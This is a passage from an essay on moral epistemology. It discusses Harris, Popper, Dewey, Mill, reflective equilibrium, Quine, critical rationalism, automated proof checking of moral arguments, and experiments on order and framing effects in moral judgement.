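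With this reply, Harris comes surprisingly close to the rationalists. He relies on a principle much like one of Sidgwick's self-evident axioms, one that no experiment supports, that everyone who thinks clearly has to accept, and that we need before we can investigate anything else in ethics. The principle is also too weak for Harris's purposes, because almost every moral theory accepts it, as with Held's example of severe pain. In his report on the contest, Blackford asked why it should follow that we must maximise the total well-being of all conscious creatures.

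Harris sometimes tries to close the gap by definition, saying that "You shouldn't lie" means the same as a statement about how lying complicates people's lives and undermines trust. Lenman quotes him as holding that it makes no sense to ask whether maximising well-being is good. Moore's open question makes this view harder to defend. So does Harris's admission, also reported by Lenman, that someone else could define morality as worshipping the gods of the Aztecs. Harris says we need not take such a person seriously. Lenman agrees that we needn't, just as we would ignore a doctor who redefined medicine as the effort to produce as many cancer cells as possible. But he thinks we can explain this by saying that we want people to be healthy and the doctor doesn't, without supposing that science has shown the doctor's goal to be mistaken.

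### Popper's objection

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought the idea of a scientific ethics was absurd. Forrester, in *Sam Harris, Popper and Morality*, quotes his reasons from two notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper says a scientific ethics might give us a code of norms, so that anyone with a difficult decision could look up the answer in the index. He objects that this would destroy personal responsibility, and with it all ethics. He suspects that people want a scientific ethics because they hope a theory will relieve them of some of their responsibility.

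This may fairly describe some people's motives, but it is a weak objection. A ship's captain with an excellent chart is still responsible for where the ship goes, and may be more to blame for hitting a rock that the chart shows. The objection also isn't specific to science. It would apply equally if philosophers could prove every moral truth from axioms, because people could look up those answers too.

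Popper's other argument is stronger. Suppose scientists tell us what the good is. If "good" doesn't mean "what we ought to do", we can ask why their discovery should concern us. Popper says a natural property of goodness would be like bitterness or sweetness, which nobody is obliged to pursue. If "good" does mean "what we ought to do", we can drop the word and ask directly what we ought to do, and the scientists' definition doesn't help us answer.

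Popper's question applies to discoveries as well as definitions, as it did to Jackson's property N, so Boyd would still face it if he replied that he was offering a discovery. He can point out that most people already care about friendship, health and the rest of the cluster. That makes his science useful to them, as medicine is useful to people who want to be well.

### Dewey's experiments with ends

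The American pragmatist John Dewey would also have disliked Popper's imaginary code, because he thought moral principles were tools for examining a situation, not a list of orders. But he disagreed with Popper about whether ethics can be a science. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that we can test our ends as well as our means, because we can't really separate them.

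Dewey begins by distinguishing what people desire from what is desirable. That you want a holiday is only a fact about you. The judgement that the holiday is *worth* wanting also predicts what will happen if you take it, including what it will cost and how you will regard it afterwards. You can test that judgement by acting on it. If you spend the fortnight on the beach worrying about the dog, you have learnt something about your end as well as the means to it.

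Dewey illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. After a house burns down with pigs inside, people touch the pigs, lick their fingers and like the taste. They then burn down more houses to get roast pork. Dewey says it would be absurd to treat roast pork as an end that is good no matter what people destroy to get it. People who see what they are doing to their houses have a reason to reconsider what they want, as well as how they get it.

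This is a sensible account of how people change their minds, and it does not require anyone to prove a first principle. It also weakens the distinction between means and ends that separates the vet's work from the moral philosopher's. But the villagers change their plan because they value their houses. Dewey can reply that they could reconsider that value too, on another occasion and in light of other things they care about. Still, the method can't show that someone should care about something unconnected to anything they already care about. If you had a wonderful holiday and never thought about the dog, your experiment would have succeeded by every standard you applied to it.

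### Mill's crisis

John Stuart Mill had an idea similar to Dewey's. He hoped to learn about the good life by trying different ways of living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* describes him as a thoroughgoing empiricist. Lee (2003), in *Experiments in Living*, quotes his statement in *On Liberty* that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically", as long as nobody injures others.

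Mill himself had been the subject of such an experiment. His father, a friend of Jeremy Bentham, educated him at home to be a perfect utilitarian who would take pleasure in whatever served the general happiness. In 1826, when Mill was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He fell into a depression that lasted for months, and later credited much of his recovery to Wordsworth's poetry.

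The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's crisis was evidence against Bentham's theory of the good, on which pleasures differ only in amount. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser 2024) quotes her standard that a conception of the good must give a person a way of understanding herself that is "personally compelling" and that can explain and resolve her predicament. Bentham's theory failed this standard because it could neither explain Mill's misery nor offer him a remedy. Mill concluded that some kinds of good are higher than others.

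Mill's depression was evidence that his father's sort of education doesn't make people happy, and that aiming directly at happiness is a poor way to get it. But a follower of Bentham could accept both points and say that the depression was bad because it was painful. Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that he never stopped believing that happiness was the goal of life. If the experiment is judged by how much pleasure it produced, its result can't refute the theory that pleasure is the only good.

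Anderson's standard is different, and Bentham's theory does fail it. But nobody learnt from Mill's depression that this was the right standard. A lonely and miserable man might join a violent sect that gives him a compelling explanation of his unhappiness and cures it. The sect's conception of the good would then seem to meet Anderson's standard, at least until he had another crisis. Her standard also concerns what makes a person's own life go well, and has little bearing on what he owes to other people.

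Schliesser describes another experiment with partly Benthamite principles, which gave the opposite result. Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, postponed child labour so that children could go to school, improved his workers' housing, and taught the villagers from an early age that their own happiness depended on the community's. He reported that the experiment had shown his principles to be "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". But he judged it by whether the workers were productive, orderly and generous to one another, and Schliesser notes that he was not especially interested in their autonomy or self-discovery. A villager who met those criteria would have counted as a success even if he felt as Mill did in 1826.

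Anderson has since applied the idea of experiments in living to the abolition of slavery, which is clearly a question of what people owe to others. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she begins a lecture on the subject with John Newton, who worked in the slave trade. Newton was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the trade at the time. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Newton had captained a slave ship and had seen far more of the trade than most of the people who persuaded him that it was wrong, so he can hardly have lacked observations.

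Anderson argues that social movements can vindicate their moral claims by establishing new ways of living. When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, ministers called it a "mighty experiment", and it tested some factual claims, such as the prediction that freed slaves could not support themselves. But sugar production in Jamaica fell because many freed people left the plantations to farm their own land. The planters took this as proof that the experiment had failed, though the people who now had farms presumably disagreed. To decide who was right, we need to know whether the freed people's lives mattered as much as the planters' sugar, which the abolitionists and planters had been arguing about before the experiment began.

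## How can errors in a moral theory be found without experiments?

Moral philosophers do much of their work by asking whether a theory is consistent, whether it treats like cases alike, whether its factual premises are true, what it implies about imagined cases, and how much it explains. For example, a planter in Jamaica who thought he was entitled to farm his own land for his own benefit, but that a freed man who did the same was shirking, owed people an explanation of the difference. People could find fault with his view without waiting for the sugar figures.

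### Consistency and like cases

Suppose a theory contains two absolute rules, that people must keep their promises and that they must save a life whenever they can. You have promised to meet a friend at the station at noon, and at five to twelve you see a child drowning in the canal. The theory now leads to a contradiction:

1. You ought to be at the station at noon.
2. You ought to pull the child out.
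3. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.
4. You cannot do both.
5. If you ought to do something, you can do it.

Lines 1 to 3 imply that you ought to do both, and lines 4 and 5 imply that this is false. The rules seemed consistent until somebody thought of the canal, so checking a theory for consistency takes imagination as well as logic. The contradiction does not show which line to give up. Ross would reject the absolute rules behind lines 1 and 2, whereas Bernard Williams rejected line 3 because he thought a person could have two obligations and be unable to fulfil both. A consistent theory can still be entirely wrong, since "everyone ought to break their promises" is as consistent as "everyone ought to keep them".

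Clarke and Hare both relied on a further requirement, that we treat like cases alike. This helps expose the excuses people make for themselves, but it does not settle how to correct the inconsistency. For example, someone may eat pork, be horrified that anyone eats dogs, and be unable to think of a relevant difference between the animals. He can become consistent either by giving up pork or by accepting that it is fine to eat dogs.

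### Facts, imagined cases and explanations

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. Anaesthetics were risky for babies, and many doctors believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for it to feel much pain. Practice changed after researchers found that babies had strong stress reactions to surgery and recovered better with proper anaesthesia. Nobody had to revise the principle that doctors should not cause needless pain. Correcting a factual premise may well take experiments, but these experiments were about pain, not about right and wrong. This kind of correction can overturn an applied verdict or an impure principle, but not the basic principles.

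Imagined cases can also count against basic principles. *Moral knowledge* (2011) describes an example taught in almost every first ethics course. If we should always produce the most happiness, then it can be right to hang an innocent person to calm a crowd that is upset about a murder. It is not right, so the principle is false. The argument is valid, and the only premise in doubt is that the hanging is not right. One reason to doubt it is that we have to assume things nobody could know, such as that the hanging will work and that the truth will never come out. A real official who felt sure of these things would probably be deceiving himself, and we may be reacting to him rather than to the case as described.

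A philosopher can protect a principle from counterexamples by adding an exception for each one. "Produce the most happiness, unless you would have to hang an innocent person to calm a crowd" fits the example but doesn't explain why the hanging is wrong. It resembles "all the coins in my pocket are silver", which may be true but is not a law of nature. We can expose such a principle by trying it on new cases or by asking why the exception holds. But explanatory power alone is not a sign of truth. "Whatever the emperor commands is right" explains every duty with a single rule, yet Ross's untidy list of duties may be closer to the truth.

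### Back to Room 306

Philosophers usually apply these checks together, in a process called reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in the 1950s. He thought we justify rules of inference by how well they fit the inferences we accept, and justify particular inferences by how well they fit the rules. When the two conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later developed the version that most philosophers discuss today. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight calls the method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

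The process begins with *considered* judgements, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In Harman's example of the healthy man in Room 306, whose organs could save five other patients, we would set aside the opinion of a doctor who had not slept for two days, or of a patient's brother. Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. Knight doubts that this is wise, because a hesitant judgement might correct the others. Someone with far-right views, for example, may feel, without much confidence, that equality has some merit.

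Now take a simple principle, a fact and a verdict:

- *Welfare:* an act is right only if no alternative would produce more total welfare.
- *Fact:* killing the man would produce more welfare than letting him go home.
- *Verdict:* it is right to let him go home.

They cannot all be true. A person who started with all three could try the following revisions:

1. *Deny the fact.* Perhaps frightened patients would avoid hospitals, as Harris could say, but that reply does not cover a killing that nobody ever finds out about.
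2. *Add a ban on killing.* This gives the right answer in Room 306. But suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think you may turn it, and the ban forbids this.
3. *Narrow the ban to killing someone as a means.* The doctor needs the man's body, whereas you do not need the person on the side track and would be delighted if he jumped clear. So the narrower ban fits both cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson then imagined that the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will miss them only if the one man's body stops it. She thought you may still turn it, although you now need him to be there. Anyone who agrees has to revise the ban again.
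4. *Apply the welfare principle to rules instead of acts.* We are all better off with a rule that lets us trust doctors, so the doctor must not operate. This explains the ban as well as stating it. But on this explanation, the man is safe because of how useful the rule is to people in general, and one can ask why someone who cares only about welfare should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good.
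5. *Give up the verdict.* A defender of the welfare principle can say that we should want doctors to feel horror at such an operation, but that the horror is a poor guide to a case as strange as this one. The principle survives, at the cost of a conclusion that few people can believe.

If we adjust only principles and judgements about cases to fit one another, we reach what Rawls called *narrow* reflective equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels preferred a *wide* version, which also brings in arguments for rival principles and theories about other subjects. For example, Rawls objected that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person. It makes sense for me to lose a foot to save my life, because I am the one who benefits. The man in Room 306 does not benefit from the five recoveries. If this difference matters, we have a reason for the ban besides its fit with our verdicts.

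To prevent double counting, Daniels required a background theory to have some support apart from the judgements that already support the principle. If your only reason for thinking that it matters who gets the benefit is your conviction about Room 306, the theory adds nothing to that conviction. But you may have other reasons, such as the judgement that a driver who injures a cyclist cannot make up for it by paying a stranger.

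Two people could use this method carefully and reach different conclusions. Knight reports that Rawls expected this, and allowed that even one person might reach different results depending on the course of her reflection. So Wei Dai's worry about the order of arguments applies here too. Rawls put the problem aside, remarking that the method was "a kind of psychology" and did not presuppose that there are objective moral truths. But this means that reaching an equilibrium isn't the same as finding out what is right.

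### The random killer

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more alarming possibility in 2010. The considered judgement of someone calm, well informed and disinterested might be that morality requires us to kill people at random from time to time. If he adjusted his other views to match, his outlook would be perfectly coherent, and he would seem to have done everything the method requires.

Knight points out that to exclude his judgement at the start, we would already need moral standards, and those might conflict with the theory we would have reached by reflection. Less controversial filters do not help much. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* notes that people readily reject judgements that come from bad information, faulty deduction or self-interest, but that many contradictory judgements remain.

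A cleverer reply is that the killer's outlook undermines itself. The method excludes judgements people make when frightened, so anyone who thinks we ought to use it should not want a world full of frightening events. Random killing would presumably create such a world. But the killer may think that secret killings are enough, or that it doesn't matter whether anybody else reflects on morality.

Knight compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. We don't blame the procedure for those conclusions. The comparison is only partly fair, because the creationist has to keep explaining away fossils, and it is hard to say what the killer has to explain away.

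Baumberger and Brun, writing about how reflective equilibrium contributes to understanding, require that enough of a person's commitments have some credibility that does not come from fitting together. This would exclude the killer if his starting judgement had no such credibility and ours did. To show this, we need an account of where the credibility comes from, which intuitionists such as Audi and Huemer were trying to give. T. M. Scanlon accepts that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in believing the result. This seems right, and it means accepting Kelly and McGrath's point that reflective equilibrium is not enough for justification.

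### Quine's charge

The American logician W. V. Quine thought that ethics in general lacked anything like the fossils. In a 1978 essay, he regretted "the methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". Scientists can compare a prediction with what nature does, but we can judge an observed act "only by our moral standards themselves". Quine concluded that science can claim some correspondence with the facts because it is linked to observation, while ethics has only coherence. He called it a bitter irony that something as important as good and evil should be less objective than subjects of no use to anyone. *Quine on Ethics* (Alican, 2021) defends his charge against ethics and divides it into claims about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity.

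Some of Quine's admirers found this surprising. Quine was famous for *holism*, the view that scientists test their beliefs in groups, so that when a prediction fails they can choose which belief to give up. Morton White, who had been his colleague at Harvard, argued that moral beliefs belong in these groups as well. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White’s Moral Pragmatism*, sets out White's example, which goes roughly like this:

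1. It is wrong to take the life of a human being.
2. A woman ended the life of the fetus in her womb.
3. Every living fetus in a woman's womb is a human being.
4. So she did something wrong.

Suppose the woman does not feel that she did anything wrong. White compares her feeling to litmus paper that turns an unexpected colour. A chemist who sees this can doubt the theory, the assumptions about what was in the flask, or in principle even the logic that led to the prediction. The woman can likewise give up the moral principle, the claim that a fetus is a human being, or in principle a law of logic. On White's view, her feeling tests all of these beliefs together.

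Quine answered that feelings are not enough like observations. He defined an *observation sentence*, roughly, as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when their senses receive the same stimulation. "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit" are examples. "That's outrageous" is not, even if everyone would say it on seeing a man beat a disabled person, because people also say it about acts that look innocent to anyone who lacks some further information. For example, a man who carries a television out of a house may be a burglar or the owner.

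White replied that the difference is one of degree, as Quine admitted. Physicists may say "That's green" because an instrument shows a certain wavelength, relying on information most people lack. Sinclair agrees that Quine has no good reason to rule out moral observation sentences. But he thinks feelings of obligation depend too heavily on a person's other beliefs to serve as the test, and puts more trust in moral sentences closely linked to what people perceive.

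White may be right about the definition, but observation doesn't get its authority from agreement among witnesses. In a town that had brought up all its people to think it outrageous for a black man and a white woman to hold hands, everyone who saw such a couple would say "That's outrageous" as promptly as they say "It's raining", and without further information. The sentence would meet Quine's standard in that town. But unlike their judgment of the couple, whether it is raining doesn't depend on where they grew up.

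Owen Flanagan, another philosopher sympathetic to Quine's outlook, thought that practice could do for ethics what observation does for science, because we can find out whether a theory of the good life is correct by seeing how well it works. *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics* (Oyedola and Oyedola, 2012) explains the reply of Roger Gibson, one of Quine's leading interpreters, that a theory works if it brings about some end, but its success does not show that the end is worth having. Quine had already allowed that we can often justify one value as a means to another. This leaves fewer values to take on trust, but some always remain. Gibson also thought that Flanagan had exaggerated Quine's holism, since Quine held that each observation sentence has empirical content of its own.

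Oyedola and Oyedola accept Gibson's criticisms of Flanagan but point out that refuting one defence of ethics does not prove the charge against ethics. They think ethics and natural science have different goals and methods, so ranking them is a mistake. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "infirmity", but neither this complaint nor Held's tests by action would show that the random killer has made a mistake.

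### Conjecture without foundations

Quine, White and Flanagan all asked what supports our moral beliefs. Popper denied that anything supports even a scientific theory, in the sense of proving it or making it probable. In his view, scientists guess and then try to show that their guesses are wrong. His German follower Hans Albert argued that nobody can supply foundations in any subject. A person who tries to justify every belief will give reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point. Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

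*Critical rationalists*, as Popper and his followers call themselves, therefore have an unusual answer to Ewing's regress argument. They think moral knowledge can begin with guesses, as long as people keep criticising those guesses.

Popper separated norms from facts, a position that *Karl Popper and Social Democracy* (Saudino, 2022) discusses as "critical dualism" and "the autonomy of ethics". He thought people make their norms and are responsible for them, but can still learn that a norm is mistaken. One example is his own proposal that governments should try to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. In 1958 R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would end human suffering, so if only suffering mattered, the ruler ought to use it. Popper had not claimed that only suffering mattered, but Smart's objection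 made it clearer, without any experiment, why he shouldn't.

The British physicist David Deutsch applies Popper's approach to morality with more confidence. In *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?* (2002), Deutsch accepts that you can't get an "ought" from an "is", but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that morality lies outside reason. According to *Book Review*, a discussion of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he thinks an argument should start with a conjecture that has problems. Someone else then offers a rival that solves them, and so on. Philosophers can make progress this way without ever proving a proposition wrong.

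In the book, Deutsch describes how facts can count against a moral claim without contradicting it. Suppose an American slave had written a best-seller. This would not have contradicted the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves. But it might have ruined the explanation that made the claim seem plausible to many people, and defenders of the claim would then have needed another explanation.

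In *ep 261 objective morality ii*, a podcast episode about Deutsch's ideas, Hall treats the moral theories that philosophers debate as sources of criticism for proposals about what to do next. If someone proposes to operate on the man in Room 306, a Kantian can object that this treats him as a store of spare parts. If someone proposes to let him go, a utilitarian can point out that five people will die. This approach is attractive because we can learn from both objections without deciding which theory is the foundation of ethics, though we still have to decide which objection is better.

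Hall also offers the rule "Do not destroy the means of error correction." The rule is a good reason to protect free speech, and perhaps a reason not to kill anyone who might have something to contribute. But if the point is to preserve as much capacity for criticism as possible, the doctor should sacrifice one critic to save five. If the rule is an absolute ban, we need a reason to prefer it to other bans. The rule also does not seem to protect Harman's cat, since cats play no part in correcting errors.

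### Does falsification carry over to morals?

You can use Room 306 against the welfare principle only if you are more confident in your verdict about the man than in the principle. Critical rationalists can accept this and add that the verdict, like the principle, is a guess. In physics, however, an experiment can settle a conflict between guesses, because physicists do not choose its result.

Engländer (2022), in *Critical rationalism and metaethics*, argues that Popper's method cannot produce moral knowledge for a reason of this kind. Some philosophers in Popper's tradition, including Ulrich Steinvorth, had proposed that moral intuitions about cases could falsify moral theories much as observations falsify scientific ones. The case against them runs roughly as follows:

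1. An observation can refute a theory because it gives us access, however fallible, to a fact that conflicts with the theory.
2. So a moral intuition can refute a moral theory in the same way only if it gives us access to a moral fact.
3. We observe facts through their effects on our senses, and moral facts have no such effects.
4. If we give up moral facts and require only that intuitions and theories cohere, we can know whether they cohere but not whether any of them is true.
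5. If we appeal to pure reason instead, we need principles that are neither analytic nor testable by observation, and a mysterious faculty for knowing them.
6. So falsification does not give us moral knowledge.

Some realists resist line 3 by comparing values to colours, which are real even though they depend on how things look to us. Engländer replies that scientists can trace how we perceive colour, from the surface that reflects light to the eye and then the brain, but claims that no regularities connect the natural properties of things with our perceiving them as good or bad. This claim is too strong, because people who see needless cruelty disapprove of it fairly regularly. Harman makes the better objection that the cruelty and the onlookers' upbringing seem to explain their disapproval, so we don't need to cite the wrongness as well.

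A rationalist would reject line 5. Ross thought that we grasp basic moral principles the way we grasp mathematical axioms, and Ewing thought that we need intuition even to follow an argument. Neither comparison would convince Engländer, who regards logic and mathematics as analytic. The argument therefore depends on whether there is synthetic a priori knowledge, which falsification alone does not settle.

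Albert accepted something like line 6. He was a non-cognitivist who held that moral norms ultimately rest on decisions, not knowledge. But as Engländer notes, he did not conclude that norms cannot be criticised rationally. For example, Albert used "ought implies can" as a bridge between facts and norms. If we discover that nobody can do what a norm requires, we have a reason to drop the norm, even if it was never true or false. A non-cognitivist can also want a set of norms that is consistent, treats like cases alike and does not depend on false beliefs.

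People who think there are no moral truths can therefore use most of the checks too, and passing them is no evidence that a theory describes moral truths. Deutsch and Albert could agree that Smart's story is a decisive objection to caring only about suffering. Deutsch would say that Smart had found a mistake about morality, while Albert could say that Smart had found a policy we would not choose once we saw what it involved.

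### What a proof checker can find

Computers can carry out part of this criticism. If we translate the welfare principle, the fact about the five patients and the verdict about Room 306 into a formal language, a theorem prover can derive a contradiction from the three together. A *model finder*, a program that searches for situations in which given statements are all true, can find such a situation for any two of them. These results show that we have to give up at least one of the three and that giving up any one is enough, but they don't show which one to give up.

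A prover can also confirm that a moral argument is valid, and a model finder can show that an argument is invalid by finding a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. When a proof fails, the person writing it has to look for what is missing. The formalizations of Gewirth and Kant revealed hidden premises in this way.

Benzmüller and colleagues have built a general framework for such work, called LogiKEy, partly so that autonomous systems can check their planned actions against explicit rules. It has separate layers for the logic of obligation, moral or legal theories, and examples. If an example gives a bad result, the user can change the theory or even the logic, the same options White gave the woman in his example. The process is much like the one Goodman described.

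The logic that LogiKEy uses is *undecidable*, which means that no program can settle every question in it. If a program finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the argument could be either valid or invalid. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often causes little trouble in practice.

Translating arguments into logical symbols is a more serious problem. Someone might argue that surgery harms patients, that it is wrong to harm patients, and that surgery is therefore wrong. If we use one symbol for "harm" throughout, a prover will accept the argument. But surgery harms patients only in the sense that it injures them, whereas it is normally wrong to harm them in the sense of leaving them worse off. Someone who understands the words has to notice that the argument needs two symbols.

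Even if the translation is perfect, the premises still have to be defended in some other way. A program could check every line of the random killer's outlook and find no errors.

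## What can experiments on moral judgement show about moral arguments?

Neither a proof checker nor a psychologist can tell us whether the random killer's premise is true, but a psychologist might find out why he accepts it. If he began to believe in random killing when a tumour started pressing on his brain, we would have a reason to distrust the belief, however well it fits with his others. Evidence like this bears on how reliable a person's moral judgement is, not on whether the principle they accept is true. Similarly, learning that a juror was drunk gives you a reason to ignore the juror's verdict, but doesn't tell you whether the defendant is guilty.

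Most of the experiments look for judgements that change when nothing relevant has changed. The argument from them goes roughly like this:

1. Someone judges an act permissible, but would have judged it wrong if the experimenter had worded the case differently or presented it at a different point in a series.
2. The wording and the order make no moral difference.
3. So one of the two judgements is mistaken.
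4. If this happens often enough, we should not trust such judgements without further support.

Experiments can test only line 1. Line 2 is a moral claim, though usually a safe one, and line 3 leaves open which judgement is mistaken. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) think psychologists can show that a way of forming moral beliefs is unreliable, but not that a moral belief is justified.

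### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Philosophers might reply that their own judgements are steadier than other people's. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that they often compare themselves to mathematicians and physicists, whose conclusions we don't doubt just because the public makes mistakes about maths and physics.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read pairs of cases affects their moral judgements. In Switch, a version of the runaway trolley case, you can divert a boxcar from five people to one. In Push, you can save the five by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports the results for professional philosophers. Among those who read a case like Push first,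 73 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54 per cent of those who read Switch first. For those with doctorates and a background in ethics, the figures were 75 and 50 per cent. Non-philosophers shifted by about the same amount. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch too, but people who have just approved of the switch still condemn the push.

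The philosophers then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), 62 per cent accepted it if they had read Switch first, and 46 per cent if they had read Push first. When the order of another pair of cases favoured the same answer, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Schwitzgebel suspects that the philosophers were choosing principles to defend verdicts they had already reached for other reasons.

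*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment that gave philosophers a good chance to do better. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, on a measure where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.8 as large. Ratings of Push moved by only 0.18.

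The order of the cases affected philosophers as much as the others. The people who had to reflect took about twice as long but were just as sensitive to order. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts alike when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did so when it came second.

The same philosophers and non-philosophers chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. When the options were described by how many people would "be saved", 32 per cent of the philosophers and 43 per cent of the non-philosophers preferred the gamble. When the same options were described by how many would "die", 79 per cent of the philosophers and 83 per cent of the non-philosophers did.

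These results are less damaging to moral principles than they first appear. Someone who thinks that either programme would be permissible makes no moral mistake by favouring one today and the other tomorrow. And a person who reads Push before Switch might learn from it, for instance, that she objects to killing one person to save five, which would give her a reason to judge Switch more harshly than someone who has not read Push yet. The question about double effect is a better test of Wei Dai's worry that our conclusions depend on the order of the arguments, because everyone had read both cases by then. The 2012 result on that question did not reappear in the larger experiment, where 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second. The experiments differed in several ways, so this does not refute the earlier finding, but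 there is much stronger evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts than that it changes their principles.

### How often would the answer have changed?

The framing of a case can influence moral judgements without the influence being large enough to matter. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tries to measure how often framing decides the answer. In one experiment she examines, participants read two versions of a case in which Nick lies about a likely defect in the car he is selling, one where the buyer is a stranger and one where the buyer is a friend. When they read the stranger version first, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse. When they read the friend version first, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that there is a 22 per cent chance that the order determined a randomly chosen person's answer. Averaging over the effects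 she collected, she concludes that about 80 per cent of judgements would have stayed the same under a different framing, and suggests that this is reliable enough for a belief to be justified until we find some reason against it.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that an individual would have answered differently. The reason is that people can change in opposite directions. If half of each group said yes, the difference would be zero even if everyone would have switched. Where p and q are the proportions who say yes in the two groups, all we can infer is this:

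|p − q| ≤ proportion who would change ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

For Nick's lie, between 22 and 46 per cent of people would have changed their answers. So on these figures, 80 per cent is an upper limit on how stable our judgements are, not a neutral estimate. Experimenters can find the true number only by giving both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

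McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wording, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. With an effect of 0.22, a random person from the group whose wording favoured higher ratings would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. About 85 per cent of the effects McDonald and colleagues compared came from the disease problem or close variants of it. Demaree-Cotton left out the original version of that problem because it asks which programme people favour, not which is morally right.

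Research on framing has held up better than research on priming, the supposed influence of subtle cues that people hardly notice. Knobe (2025) contrasts the two in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, and many famous priming results have failed to replicate. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, and both groups were susceptible overall. The philosophers did better in one case, about a man who can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, but the wording had no significant effect on the philosophers' answers.

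People can also remove some of the inconsistencies in their moral judgements. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They judged the two cases differently in 62 per cent of the pairs. When they judged the cases again, 46 per cent of these inconsistencies disappeared completely, and the share was higher when both cases were on the screen together. But a person can remove an inconsistency by changing either answer, and the experiment does not show that people changed the wrong one.

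All these experiments test people's verdicts about particular cases, mostly ones they find hard. They do not show that rewording a case makes people stop thinking that a promise counts for something. Ross regarded our verdicts about what to do as only probable opinions, so he could accept most of the evidence.

### Greene's scanner and Berker's reply

The American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene thinks experiments can help us choose between moral theories, as well as reveal that people are inconsistent. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas like Push produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and "impersonal" ones like Switch in areas associated with working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. A later reanalysis, however,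 traced this difference largely to a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm.

Greene concluded that we have two ways of making moral judgements. One is fast and emotional and tends to produce verdicts that Kant would like, such as that you must not push the man. The other is slow and deliberate and tends to produce utilitarian verdicts. In "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008), he used this theory against Kantian ethics. The part of his argument that has attracted most discussion runs roughly as follows:

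1. We condemn Push because of an emotional reaction to harming someone at close quarters.
2. Whether a harm happens at close quarters makes no moral difference.
3. So our reaction responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So we should give it no weight, and rely on reasoning about consequences instead.

The evidence for line 1 is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman included a case called Drop, in which you pull a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. His death is a means to saving the five, as in Push, but you don't touch him. The average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. Pushing the man by hand therefore seems to account for about half the difference between Push and Switch. This supports Greene, but he needs another explanation for the rest. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, surveys evidence that ordinary people often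 reason tacitly with rules about intentions and about using people as means.

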